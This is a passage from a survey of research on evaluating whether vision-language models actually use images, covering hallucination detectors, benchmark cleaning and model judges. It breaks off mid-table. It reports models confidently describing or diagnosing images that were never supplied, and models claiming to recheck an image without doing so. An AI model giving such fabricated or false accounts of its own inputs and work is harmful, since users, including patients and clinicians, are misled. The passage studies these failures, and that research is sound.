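For photographs of a bonfire, the human story scored 0.993, 0.933 and 0.968. A story by TAPM, a model built for visual storytelling, scored 0.992, 0.597 and 0.938, a distance of 0.12 from the human story. BLIP-2's string of flat captions was close to the human story on grounding, at 1.024, but scored only 0.294 on coherence, so its distance was 0.29. Over the whole test set, LLaVA came closest to the human stories, with an average distance of 0.16.

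People still preferred the human stories to those of LLaVA and an improved TAPM, the two closest models. One reason is that the distance compares only scores, so a story about the wrong event can have the same three scores as the human story. For TAPM, the distance was only slightly larger when judges preferred the human story (0.279) than when they thought the two equally good (0.243). For LLaVA, the difference was small enough to be chance.

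The judges' explanations cover qualities that the scores do not measure. The judges marked down stories that described events without an overall plot, and generally liked stories that expressed emotion. For one set of photographs, all five preferred a story about a newly married couple's first meal together, which scored 0.815 for grounding, to one that listed the table, the guests and the food, which scored 1.341. But they did not accept every invention, and four of the five voted against a story in which a pumpkin leaves "no survivors" in revenge for its stolen seeds.

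*On the Challenges in Evaluating Visually Grounded Stories* (Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer models and a dataset of film stills. Qwen2.5-VL came closest to the human stories, with a distance of 0.163, compared with 0.200 to 0.238 for the other models. Its gain was largest in grounding. The researchers read a sample of the stories and found that the scores did not fully reflect confused topics, characters or emotions. One weaker story moved from a lost earring to a stack of money and ended with people about to take off in helicopters for battle.

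### Can models find the false sentences?

GROOViST and CLIPScore rely on similarity, but a vision-language model can check a sentence against the image directly. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such detectors find mistakes that real models make. The researchers collected detailed captions from ten models, along with images that five other models had generated from text. Annotators labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, where "unknown" covered smells, wind and objects too small to recognise. About 104,000 sentences remained after the researchers dropped the unknown ones, and 16,800 of these were incorrect. ShareGPT, an older captioning model, made a mistake in 26.6% of its sentences and GPT-5 in 6.5%.

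Each detector gave every sentence a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the percentage of the time each detector would score a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
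| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 |

Better captioning models make mistakes that are harder to detect. Detectors were also poor at finding mistakes in their own captions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2 on its own captions, but every detector did poorly on them, so bias towards its own output explains only part of that score. Detectors did worst on mistakes about the direction an object faces and the number of objects. They also gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not those sentences were correct.

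Saito and colleagues paired correct and incorrect sentences with random images and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. The incorrect sentences were more probable, which suggests why the mistakes are hard to notice. A detector that relies on its language prior will tend to accept them. Even when told that a sentence contained a mistake, the best model the researchers tested on this task located only 24.2% of the wrong segments.

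The researchers rechecked 539 sentences and found 97% of the labels right. An error rate of 3% matters little for ShareGPT, but it is nearly half of GPT-5's 6.5%, so some of the detectors' apparent failures on the best captions may be labelling mistakes. Newer models may also be better detectors than the ones in the table. Still, anyone automating the check should first test the detector on captions from the model under evaluation, because good results on a weaker model's captions are little evidence that it will work on a stronger model's.

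### Checking against a list of facts

Another approach is to check the text against a list of facts prepared from the image. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides 10,718 such checks for 1,038 crowded images, including charts, documents and app screens. Each image has about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong. A description that fails on any essential fact scores zero, even if it gets every other detail right. Otherwise, its score is the share of those details it gets right.

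Of 25 models, Seed-2.0-Lite did best with 70.07%, just ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 69.88%. Qwen3.5, the best open model, scored 61.61% and GPT-4o only 12.59%. Most models did especially poorly on app screens and web pages.

Wei and colleagues emphasise that models pass most single checks but much less often pass all the essential ones for an image, which they call a "reliability gap". Much of this gap may arise simply because the chances of error add up over several checks. A model that passes each check 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will pass four out of four only 66% of the time. The gap still matters to users, since someone who copies figures from a table needs all of them to be right, but it does not prove that models have special difficulty combining facts.

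The marking program receives the list and the text but not the image, which makes it inexpensive to run. A second marking program ranked three models in the same order. However, a false statement about something not on the list does not lower the score, so the test measures coverage of chosen facts better than overall faithfulness. The list also comes from descriptions that three leading models wrote and revised together. Wei and colleagues discarded images on which the models did not reach agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest ones, and people checked the rest.

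The scores rank five models in the same order as public votes on VisionArena. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and voters there also like long answers.

### When claims and rankings disagree

Claim checking and human ranking will probably give different results when readers value something besides accuracy. The flat captions of the bonfire would do well on a claim check, but few people would choose them as a story. A publisher of stories should rely on the ranking and use the claim check only to find contradictions that would annoy a reader who can see the photographs.

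The rankings and the claim check should also disagree when judges miss mistakes in a long, polished text. The claim check is then the more trustworthy result if the eventual reader will not see the image, or if a developer wants to know what to repair.

When the claim check disagrees with the human rankings, the check is sometimes wrong. A simple count gives the same weight to calling a funeral a wedding as to getting the colour of a chair wrong, while people who rank the texts will rightly care more about the funeral. If that explains the disagreement, the evaluator should give important claims more weight or make them essential, as Wei and colleagues do. The rules about invention can also be too strict. If judges keep preferring stories that lose points for naming the characters, the rules should probably allow names.

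Asking judges to weigh precision and informativeness, as CapArena does, makes a ranking more like a claim check, but each judge must still find the mistakes. An evaluation can also use both methods. A hospital could use a claim check to exclude any system that invents findings, then have radiologists rank the remaining systems' reports. Developers of a story app could start with the ranking and check claims only in the winning system's stories.

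## Withholding or swapping the image given to the model

Checking a statement against the image shows whether it is true, but the model could have written a true statement without using the image. To find out what the image contributed, an evaluator can have the model write again with no image or with the wrong one, then ask people who can see the correct image to compare the new text with the original. If they like the text written without the image as much as the original, their approval of the original is not evidence that the model used the image.

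The judges see the true image throughout, and only the model's input changes. (Taking the image away from a model judge is a separate check, which tests the judge.) These invented results are for 400 photographs, with one vote on each pair of captions:

| Caption written with the true image, compared with one written with | Win rate |
|---|---|
| an unrelated image | 97% |
| a similar image | 71% |
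| no image | 54% |

The 97% shows very little, because an unrelated image makes the test too easy, as it does when judges see the wrong photographs. The 71% is better evidence. If the photograph shows a dog on a beach and the similar image shows another dog on another beach, both captions have the right topic, so the votes depend on details. The 54% has a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 59%, so the judges may not prefer the captions written with the true image.

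These results are compatible because a caption written without an image is often vague and gives judges little to object to, while one written for another beach gets many details of this one wrong. The model in the example does use its image, but the judges' approval alone would not have shown that.

Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Narrowing the confidence interval to two percentage points either way would take about 2,400 votes. If ties are allowed, having the model caption the true image twice also helps. The two captions will differ slightly by chance, and the share of ties between them shows how similar two captions can be expected to look.

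When the image is withheld, some models reply that there is no image to describe, and judges will prefer almost any caption to that reply. If a model declines 60% of the time and judges split evenly on the rest, the captions written with the image win 80% of the comparisons, even though judges showed no preference between actual captions. Evaluators should report such replies separately and calculate the win rate from the other pairs.

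### Two earlier human studies

An experiment from 2020 came close to this design. For stills from films, models wrote what might have happened before, what might happen next and what the people in the image wanted. Judges looked at 200 stills and decided whether each sentence was likely, by majority vote among three judges. They accepted 61.0% of the sentences from a model given both image and text, 50.1% from a model given text alone, and 81.4% of those written by people.

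The comparison measures what the image added to a good written description, which was about 11 points. The text-only model received a description of the event and the place, written by someone who had seen the still, so it already had much of the image's content in words. Without the description, the image made a larger difference. Two models that received only the image had 34.4% and 38.2% of their sentences accepted, compared with 4.6% for a model that received neither. The 11-point gain is probably real. Each model wrote 15 sentences per still, and even if all 15 were always accepted or rejected together, the gain would be about 2.2 standard errors.

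Jafaritazehjani, Gatt and Tanti (2019) found a smaller difference in *Visually grounded generation of entailments from premises*. They trained models to generate a sentence that follows from a photograph, its caption or both. For a caption about four men in wheelchairs on a basketball court, the text-only model generated "The men are playing basketball." The model given both generated a sentence saying that the players were in the court, and the image-only model generated "A man is playing a game."

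Twenty people judged sentences for 90 photographs. The researchers counted how often the judges said a sentence followed "totally" from the input. The model given both image and text did slightly better than the text-only model, but not significantly so (z = 1.61, p > .1). The model with both inputs clearly beat the image-only model (z = 7.80).

This study is weaker evidence about grounding than it appears, because judges saw only what the model had received. They judged the text-only model's sentences against the caption alone, so they could not have noticed if a sentence contradicted the photograph. The training data also did little to make the models use the photographs, because the people who wrote the example sentences had seen only the captions.

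Both studies trained a separate model for each kind of input, so no model was tested on a kind of input it wasn't trained on. This design shows how well a model can do without images, but not how much a model given images relies on them.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues tested models without the images they normally receive. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions across 20 categories. The questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", refer to an image, but none is attached. The models they studied included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic.

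The researchers call a confident description of a missing image a mirage. The average mirage rate was over 60%. GPT-5 classified the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluations do, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5's answer was kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was heart muscle.

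Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Across all five kinds, it named diseases much more often than it found nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers. The prompt falsely listed one attachment, which makes the test harsher than leaving an image out. But software that loses a file after recording the upload could produce the same input.

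How often mirages occur depends heavily on the setting. Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in the companies' own chat apps than through the developer interfaces, until they added the line about an attachment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a test in which all the images were removed from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The earlier model o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. GPT-5's rate is far below the average in the Phantom-0 test, although the questions and prompts were different.

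Newer models, whose rates could be higher or lower, have replaced all of these. OpenAI's figures show a large improvement from one model to the next, while Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

### Benchmark scores without the images

A mirage can contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Their mirage score is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The models averaged 70–80%. Scores across the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

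These scores overstate how much the models can work out from the text, because they include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions in the version they used. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

Subtracting the accuracy expected from random guessing gives a fairer figure. The table shows this figure for GPT-5.1, calculated from the paper's counts. The last column is not in the paper.

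| Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 could still do about half as well without the images as with them.

The paper also states that the models' accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but its own counts do not fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32%, and 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. The counts may come from a run with a different prompt, which matters because naming the benchmark in the prompt significantly raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

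Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

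The small model could not read X-rays at all. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which the radiologists had no chance to study. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model used the X-rays, although this result does not show that the other models ignored them.

### Being told to guess

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images. On all three benchmarks they tried, it was less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the prompt left it to assume there was an image. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better in 23 when left to assume an image, better in five when told to guess, and equally well in two. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

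The researchers infer that the model works differently when it answers as if it had an image, apparently using patterns in the question that it does not use when openly guessing. That is possible, but the result comes from one model, and the instruction to guess may instead have made it more cautious or less thorough.

Asking a model to guess the answers will probably miss some of the questions that need no image. The same applies to captions and stories. A model that knows the image is missing may hedge, and judges will then mark its text down for hedging. It is worth trying one prompt that says the image is missing and one that doesn't, then comparing the original text with the more convincing of the two results.

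### Removing the questions that need no image

B-Clean, a procedure that Asadi and colleagues propose, removes compromised questions from an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. As an optional step, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, and remove whatever it can also answer.
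4. Run all the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

Without the optional step, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after.

| Benchmark | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
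| MMMU-Pro | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |

B-Clean also removes questions that a model answers correctly by chance, so the shares removed don't show that three quarters of the questions can be answered from the text. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 49% of questions with five options and 58% of those with four. Removing these questions makes the cleaned benchmark small but not unfair.

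A model that guesses correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. The questions that B-Clean keeps are a better test of whether a model uses the image, because all three models got them wrong without it. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on these questions, and one that picked at random would score 20–25%.

GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so the images clearly made a difference. On MicroVQA, all three models scored about as well as random guessing, which gives little evidence that the images helped with the remaining questions. Those questions may also be harder than average, even for a model that makes full use of the image.

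Two models swapped ranks on MedXpertQA-MM and on MMMU-Pro after the cleaning, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text had inflated some of the original scores. But the new gap is only five questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and ten out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM, so either could be due to chance. They also warn that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models that took part, because adding another model would remove more questions.

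### How a model can learn to answer without looking

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model learns by assigning high probability to the correct answer, A, given a question, Q, and an image, V. The researchers show that the best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

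where H measures how uncertain the answer is given what follows the bar. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

If 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and the rest are green, a model that ignores the images loses only 0.29 bits per question about a banana's colour. If four colours were equally common, it would lose two bits. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the answer is easy to predict without it. Ordinary training data also contains no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn to decline them.

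*Mirage Probes*, which compares a model's responses with and without an image, suggests that mirages come in two kinds. In the first, which the researchers call textual bias, the model can get the answer from the question alone, as might happen when the question includes a long case history. In the second, which they call a spurious image, the question does not contain the answer but leads the model to form something like a picture of its own and answer from that. The question "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" might have this effect.

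The researchers reworded each question four times and collected responses from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model responded that it could not answer without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it had the image.

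On VQA-RAD, probes on the models' main internal layers were right 75% and 72% of the time when tested on pairs of responses to differently worded versions of the same question. Guessing would give 50%, and a classifier given only the words of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time. The probes were less accurate on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, and the researchers attribute this to a mixture of both kinds of mirage.

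Some probes reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD, but they may partly have detected that the model had declined to answer. They used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, and the labels also depend on its response without the image.

The researchers also measured how much the question alone helps a model find the right answer:

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | an empty prompt)

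For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The VQA-RAD questions made the right answer less probable on average, yet the model often answered them as if it had an image. This fits the idea of spurious images, but *Mirage Probes* presents the two kinds as a hypothesis, because the researchers did not change the internal activity to see whether the answers changed. If the hypothesis is right, rewriting questions so that they contain fewer clues to the answer will prevent only one of the two kinds.

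### Giving the model the wrong image

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, pairing each question in turn with its true image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. A question about a chest X-ray might come with another patient's X-ray or with a photograph of a shop sign. When the image did not support the question, the models answered as if it did in 45% to 88% of cases. The program that judged the answers tended to overcount these cases, so the true rates are probably lower.

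Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with the lowest rate, did this for 74% of the black images, 38% of the wrong images of the same kind and 24% of the wrong images of a different kind. Larger versions did better overall, but even the 72-billion-parameter version had a rate of 28%.

Responses to a wrong image are harder to score than responses to a black one. Another patient's X-ray may happen to show what the question asks about, so the same answer is correct for both X-rays. Two people who checked the responses disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong image of the same kind, and on 13 of 140 with a black image. Before using a wrong image, an evaluator should confirm that its correct answer differs from the original's.

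Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, swapped the image while the model was still working. They made 800 pairs of nearly identical images, mostly for mathematical problems, in which the two images had different correct answers. After a model had reasoned about the first image, the researchers replaced it with the second, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. A model that looked at the image again should have found the new answer.

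Most of the time it did not. The largest model, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of questions correctly in the ordinary test but only 34.1% after the swap. Accuracy fell by 18 to 60 points across the 15 open models, and the reasoning versions usually did much worse than the non-reasoning ones. Shi and colleagues could not test closed models because outsiders cannot change the input to those models in the middle of an answer.

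The models could read the second image. They did about equally well on both images when given each one separately. When a user sent a new message after the swap asking the largest model to check the image again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%. Doubling the weight a smaller model gave the image raised its accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

So a model's statement that it has checked the picture is not evidence that it has. The models usually solved the problem correctly with the first image, so the experiment does not show that they ignored it. They went wrong when they kept relying on that reasoning after the image had changed. Images do not normally change halfway through an answer, so a model that missed the swap may still have used the first image properly. To test whether the image affected a caption, an evaluator should start again with the new image instead of swapping it midway.

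### Using one image out of several

A visual story has about five photographs, and a model could write the whole story from one of them. Removing all five would change the story even if the model had used only one, so the evaluator has to remove some and keep others to find out which ones the model uses.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, did this for questions about several images. They found that, of 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks, 21.2% could be answered from one image and another 3.0% from the question alone. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the checking, and a person settled their disagreements.

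They then tested 23 open models with all the images, with one image and with none, turning the hidden images grey. This formula gives the share of the total benefit that one image provides:

ρ = (accuracy with one − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

If a model scores 40% with no images, 55% with one and 60% with all, ρ is 0.75. The median ρ was 0.78 for questions that the check had rejected as needing at most one image, and 0.18 for those it had kept. The high median for rejected questions is unsurprising, given how the researchers chose the questions, but the low median for the kept ones confirms that they require more than one image.

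Models also seem to rely on one image when a question requires several. For three models that Cho and colleagues examined closely, 75–85% of the wrong answers matched an answer the same model had given when shown only one image. A randomly chosen wrong option would have matched such an answer about half the time. Misleading questions could explain some of the matches, but the pattern remained when they excluded wrong answers that the model also gave with no images.

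When a model writes a story from several photographs, an evaluator could replace only the fourth and have the model write the story again. If the fourth sentence still describes the old photograph, its content probably came from the other photographs or from what such stories usually say. If the judges see no difference between the new story and the original, their approval of the original is not evidence that the model used the fourth photograph.

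### What to put in the image's place

A blank image is an unusual input, and a model may respond to the blankness itself. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions plus questions with black images that it should decline. In the test, it declined every question with a black image but still answered 92% of the questions with wrong images as if the image supported the answer, a failure that a test using only black images would have missed.

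Training on all four kinds of image worked better, reducing the overall rate to between 3% and 18% across the models and training runs, although some of them then declined many questions about good images.

One precaution is to try several substitutes. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) used a black image, a white image, random noise and no image at all, and took the most common of the four answers. Cho and colleagues repeated their test with images from other questions instead of grey ones. The median ρ was then 0.65 for the rejected questions and 0.14 for the others, so their result did not depend on using grey images.

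Editing the true image avoids most of these difficulties, because everything except one detail stays the same. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies this to well-known optical illusions, which models may have memorised. A reliable model should change its answer if an edit reverses the right answer, and keep it if the edit makes no difference to the question. Many models gave the same answer either way. Edits that make no difference are also needed because, without them, a model that changes its answer after every edit would pass. An evaluator could turn the banana green in one version and move the fruit bowl in another, and only the first edit should change what the model writes about the banana's colour.

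## Using models as judges in place of people

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often have a vision-language model make them instead. The judge receives an image, two texts and instructions, and outputs which text it selects. Developers also use judges to filter training data and to reward models during training, so a judge's mistakes can spread to the models trained this way.

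CapArena-Auto is a good example of how well a model can judge captions in place of people. Cheng and colleagues developed it after collecting thousands of human votes on pairs of captions. A new model describes 600 photographs, and GPT-4o compares each description with those of three baseline models of differing ability. The new model gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. A test costs about $4. People took 142 seconds per comparison on average, so one person would need about 71 hours for the same 1,800 comparisons.

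The resulting order of systems has a rank correlation of 0.943 (94.3%) with the human ranking. This is not the percentage of verdicts that were right. Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret, was 0.824. For 14 systems, this means that 83 of the 91 possible pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking and eight were reversed.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Verdicts on individual pairs matched human ones much less often. Without a reference caption, GPT-4o agreed with people on 62.8% of the pairs, where each verdict could be a win for either side or a tie. Two people agreed with each other on 68.3%.

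A model's mistakes on single pairs, like a human judge's, can cancel out over many images, but only if they do not favour particular systems. Suppose system A should win 70% of its comparisons with system B, and a judge gets half of the comparisons right and guesses the rest at random. A still wins 60%, and over 600 images the judge will almost certainly put A first. Cheng and colleagues found that the win rates GPT-4o gave the systems differed from the human ones by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for METEOR.

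A judge can also rank systems correctly for reasons unrelated to the images. A rule that always chose the longer caption agreed with people on 58.5% of the pairs, only about four points less than GPT-4o, and its ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.710. A judge that measured detail more subtly than by counting words might do even better without using the images, but it would overrate a system that wrote detailed descriptions full of mistakes.

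CapArena-Auto also gives its judge a human-written caption of the image, so the judge could find some mistakes by comparing texts. This caption raised the correlation between the rankings from 0.930 to 0.943 but did not change agreement on single pairs.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, normally withholds the images from its judge, which checks each answer against a reference answer and a list of criteria. The judge therefore cannot misread an image, but like the marking program in *PerceptionRubrics*, it cannot detect a false detail that the reference does not cover.

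### Judging with and without the image

For judges that do receive the image, an obvious test is to take it away. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, did this with two benchmarks of human preferences between answers to questions about images. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs of answers, and VL-RewardBench has 1,247 that the benchmark's makers chose to be difficult. A judge's accuracy is how often it picks the answer that people preferred, and the researchers define:

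image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The table shows accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge and the image reliance score, in percentage points, on both benchmarks.

| Judge | With image | Without image | Image reliance | Image reliance, VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
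| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 59.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 | 2.5 |

Across the six judges, the score stayed below 3 points on the first benchmark and below 5 on the second. Two judges did slightly better on the first benchmark without the image.

The score can be low even if the image changes many verdicts. If removing the image turned 11% of the verdicts from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, a fifth of them would change, but the score would be only 2 points. The score also depends on the pairs, because the image can add little when the judge can usually tell from the text alone which answer people preferred. In the manga translation study, by contrast, the images helped the judge considerably.

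### A preference for the richer answer

Zou and colleagues suspected that the judges were choosing the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more explanation, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one of their examples, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly stated that the name was not visible, while the second gave a name that was supposedly carved on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image did not show a name.

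To measure this, they had GPT-4o read each pair without the image and pick the more informative answer. People who did the same for 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with it 91% and 94% of the time. The researchers then divided the pairs into those where people had preferred the more informative answer and those where they had preferred the less informative one. They treat the second group as cases where the richer answer is wrong, though people may sometimes just have wanted a shorter reply. The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups is its informativeness bias:

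informativeness bias = accuracy when the richer answer is right − accuracy when it is wrong

| Judge | Richer answer right | Richer answer wrong | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

When the richer answer was wrong, all four judges chose correctly less than half the time. Their overall accuracy was higher because the richer answer was wrong in only 32% of the pairs. A program that always chose the richer answer would score 68%, better than any judge in the table. When the researchers balanced the pairs where the richer answer was right with those where it was wrong, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

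A judge can show a large informativeness bias without valuing detail too highly. If it cannot make out the image, it has only the texts to go by, and choosing the more detailed one is reasonable. Zou and colleagues argue that their judges could see the images well enough, but they support this with examples like the park and do not report how often such cases occurred.

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, number or position, while keeping the wording fluent and the reasoning intact. The judge had to score the correct answer higher than the altered one. They also asked the judge directly about the image to check whether it could identify the detail.

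Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to favour the correct answer on 30.5% of the pairs. It also got the direct question wrong on 14.0% of the pairs, but got it right on the other 16.4%. For Flex-Judge, a model of similar size trained for judging, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. More than half of each model's failures therefore had a cause other than vision. Both models are small, so the proportions may be different for larger ones. The same judges were more than 80% accurate when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, which they could detect from the text.

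Training can reduce both kinds of failure. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge to rank correct answers above answers with a visual error, and to rank those above answers that also had bad reasoning. Its failure rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%.

Informative answers are usually longer, and people also tend to favour length, so length might explain the result. To check this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordiness, but no new information, until the two answers were within five words of the same length. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length accounts for some of the bias but probably not most of it. However, the padding may have made the shorter answers worse to read, which could have kept the bias higher than it would be between answers of naturally equal length.

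### Correcting both answers first

BIRCH, the remedy that Zou and colleagues propose, makes the judge write out what is true before it compares the answers:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image and removes any claims that the image does not support. For instance, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" if the exact model is unclear.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor.
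3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses between them.

A simpler method is to have the judge answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the first benchmark from 66.5% to 65.1%. The judge made fewer mistakes when the richer answer was wrong, but it also rejected true details that its own answer omitted. The anchor avoids this because it covers everything in both answers.

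BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8% and Llama 3.2 Vision's from 65.3% to 75.1%, the largest gain. Weaker models gained less, probably because a model has to detect mistakes before it can correct them. LLaVA-1.5, for example, went from 56.2% to 59.5%. The method took about twice as long per pair on one model the researchers timed.

The bias is smaller but still large. When the richer answer was wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Sometimes the judge copied a mistake into the anchor, such as "5.2 million" where the right figure was 5,200 million. In other cases the anchor was correct, but the judge still chose the richer answer.

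All these scores use human preferences that Zou and colleagues corrected by hand after finding many mistakes. In one case, people preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, although the photograph clearly shows far more than 27. The corrections seem reasonable, but they make the scores hard to compare with those from other studies. The mistakes also show that a judge trained to imitate people could learn to prefer confident detail.

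### Changing the image to see whether the verdict follows

Removing the image tests a judge in a situation that will rarely arise in practice. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) instead change what the image shows. Suppose a text claims that the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it is red. A good judge should mark the text as wrong. If someone then recolours the bar blue without changing the text, the claim becomes true and the verdict should change.

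The researchers measure this with the verdict grounding score:

verdict grounding score = share of verdicts that change when the edit makes the claim true − share that change when the image file is re-encoded with the same content

The second share removes changes unrelated to the content. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows the truth scores 1.

A second test, the detection test, uses only the original image. The judge scores a correct text and a copy with one false visual claim, and the detection rate is how often the correct text scores higher. If the false claim is as plausible as the true one, a judge that ignores the image should have a detection rate of at most 50%.

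The second test is needed because a low verdict grounding score has two possible explanations. The judge may ignore the image, or it may use the image but miss the edit. For example, if it still reads the recoloured bar as red, its verdict will stay the same. The detection test can distinguish these cases, because a judge that reliably detects false claims about the original image must be using that image.

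Under some simplifying assumptions, the two scores also show how much harder the edited images were to read. The main assumption is that a verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading of the detail matches the claim. Then:

accuracy in reading the originals − accuracy in reading the edited images = detection rate − verdict grounding score − share of verdicts that change after re-encoding

On charts, GPT-4o had a detection rate of 0.58 and a verdict grounding score of 0.27, and 8% of its verdicts changed after re-encoding. It therefore read the edited charts correctly about 23 percentage points less often than the originals.

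Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four sets of images. These are the results for the judges with the highest and lowest average verdict grounding scores:

| Images | Gemini-3.5-Flash: verdict grounding | Gemini-3.5-Flash: detection | Llama-3.2-Vision: verdict grounding | Llama-3.2-Vision: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (100) | 0.61 | 0.72 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
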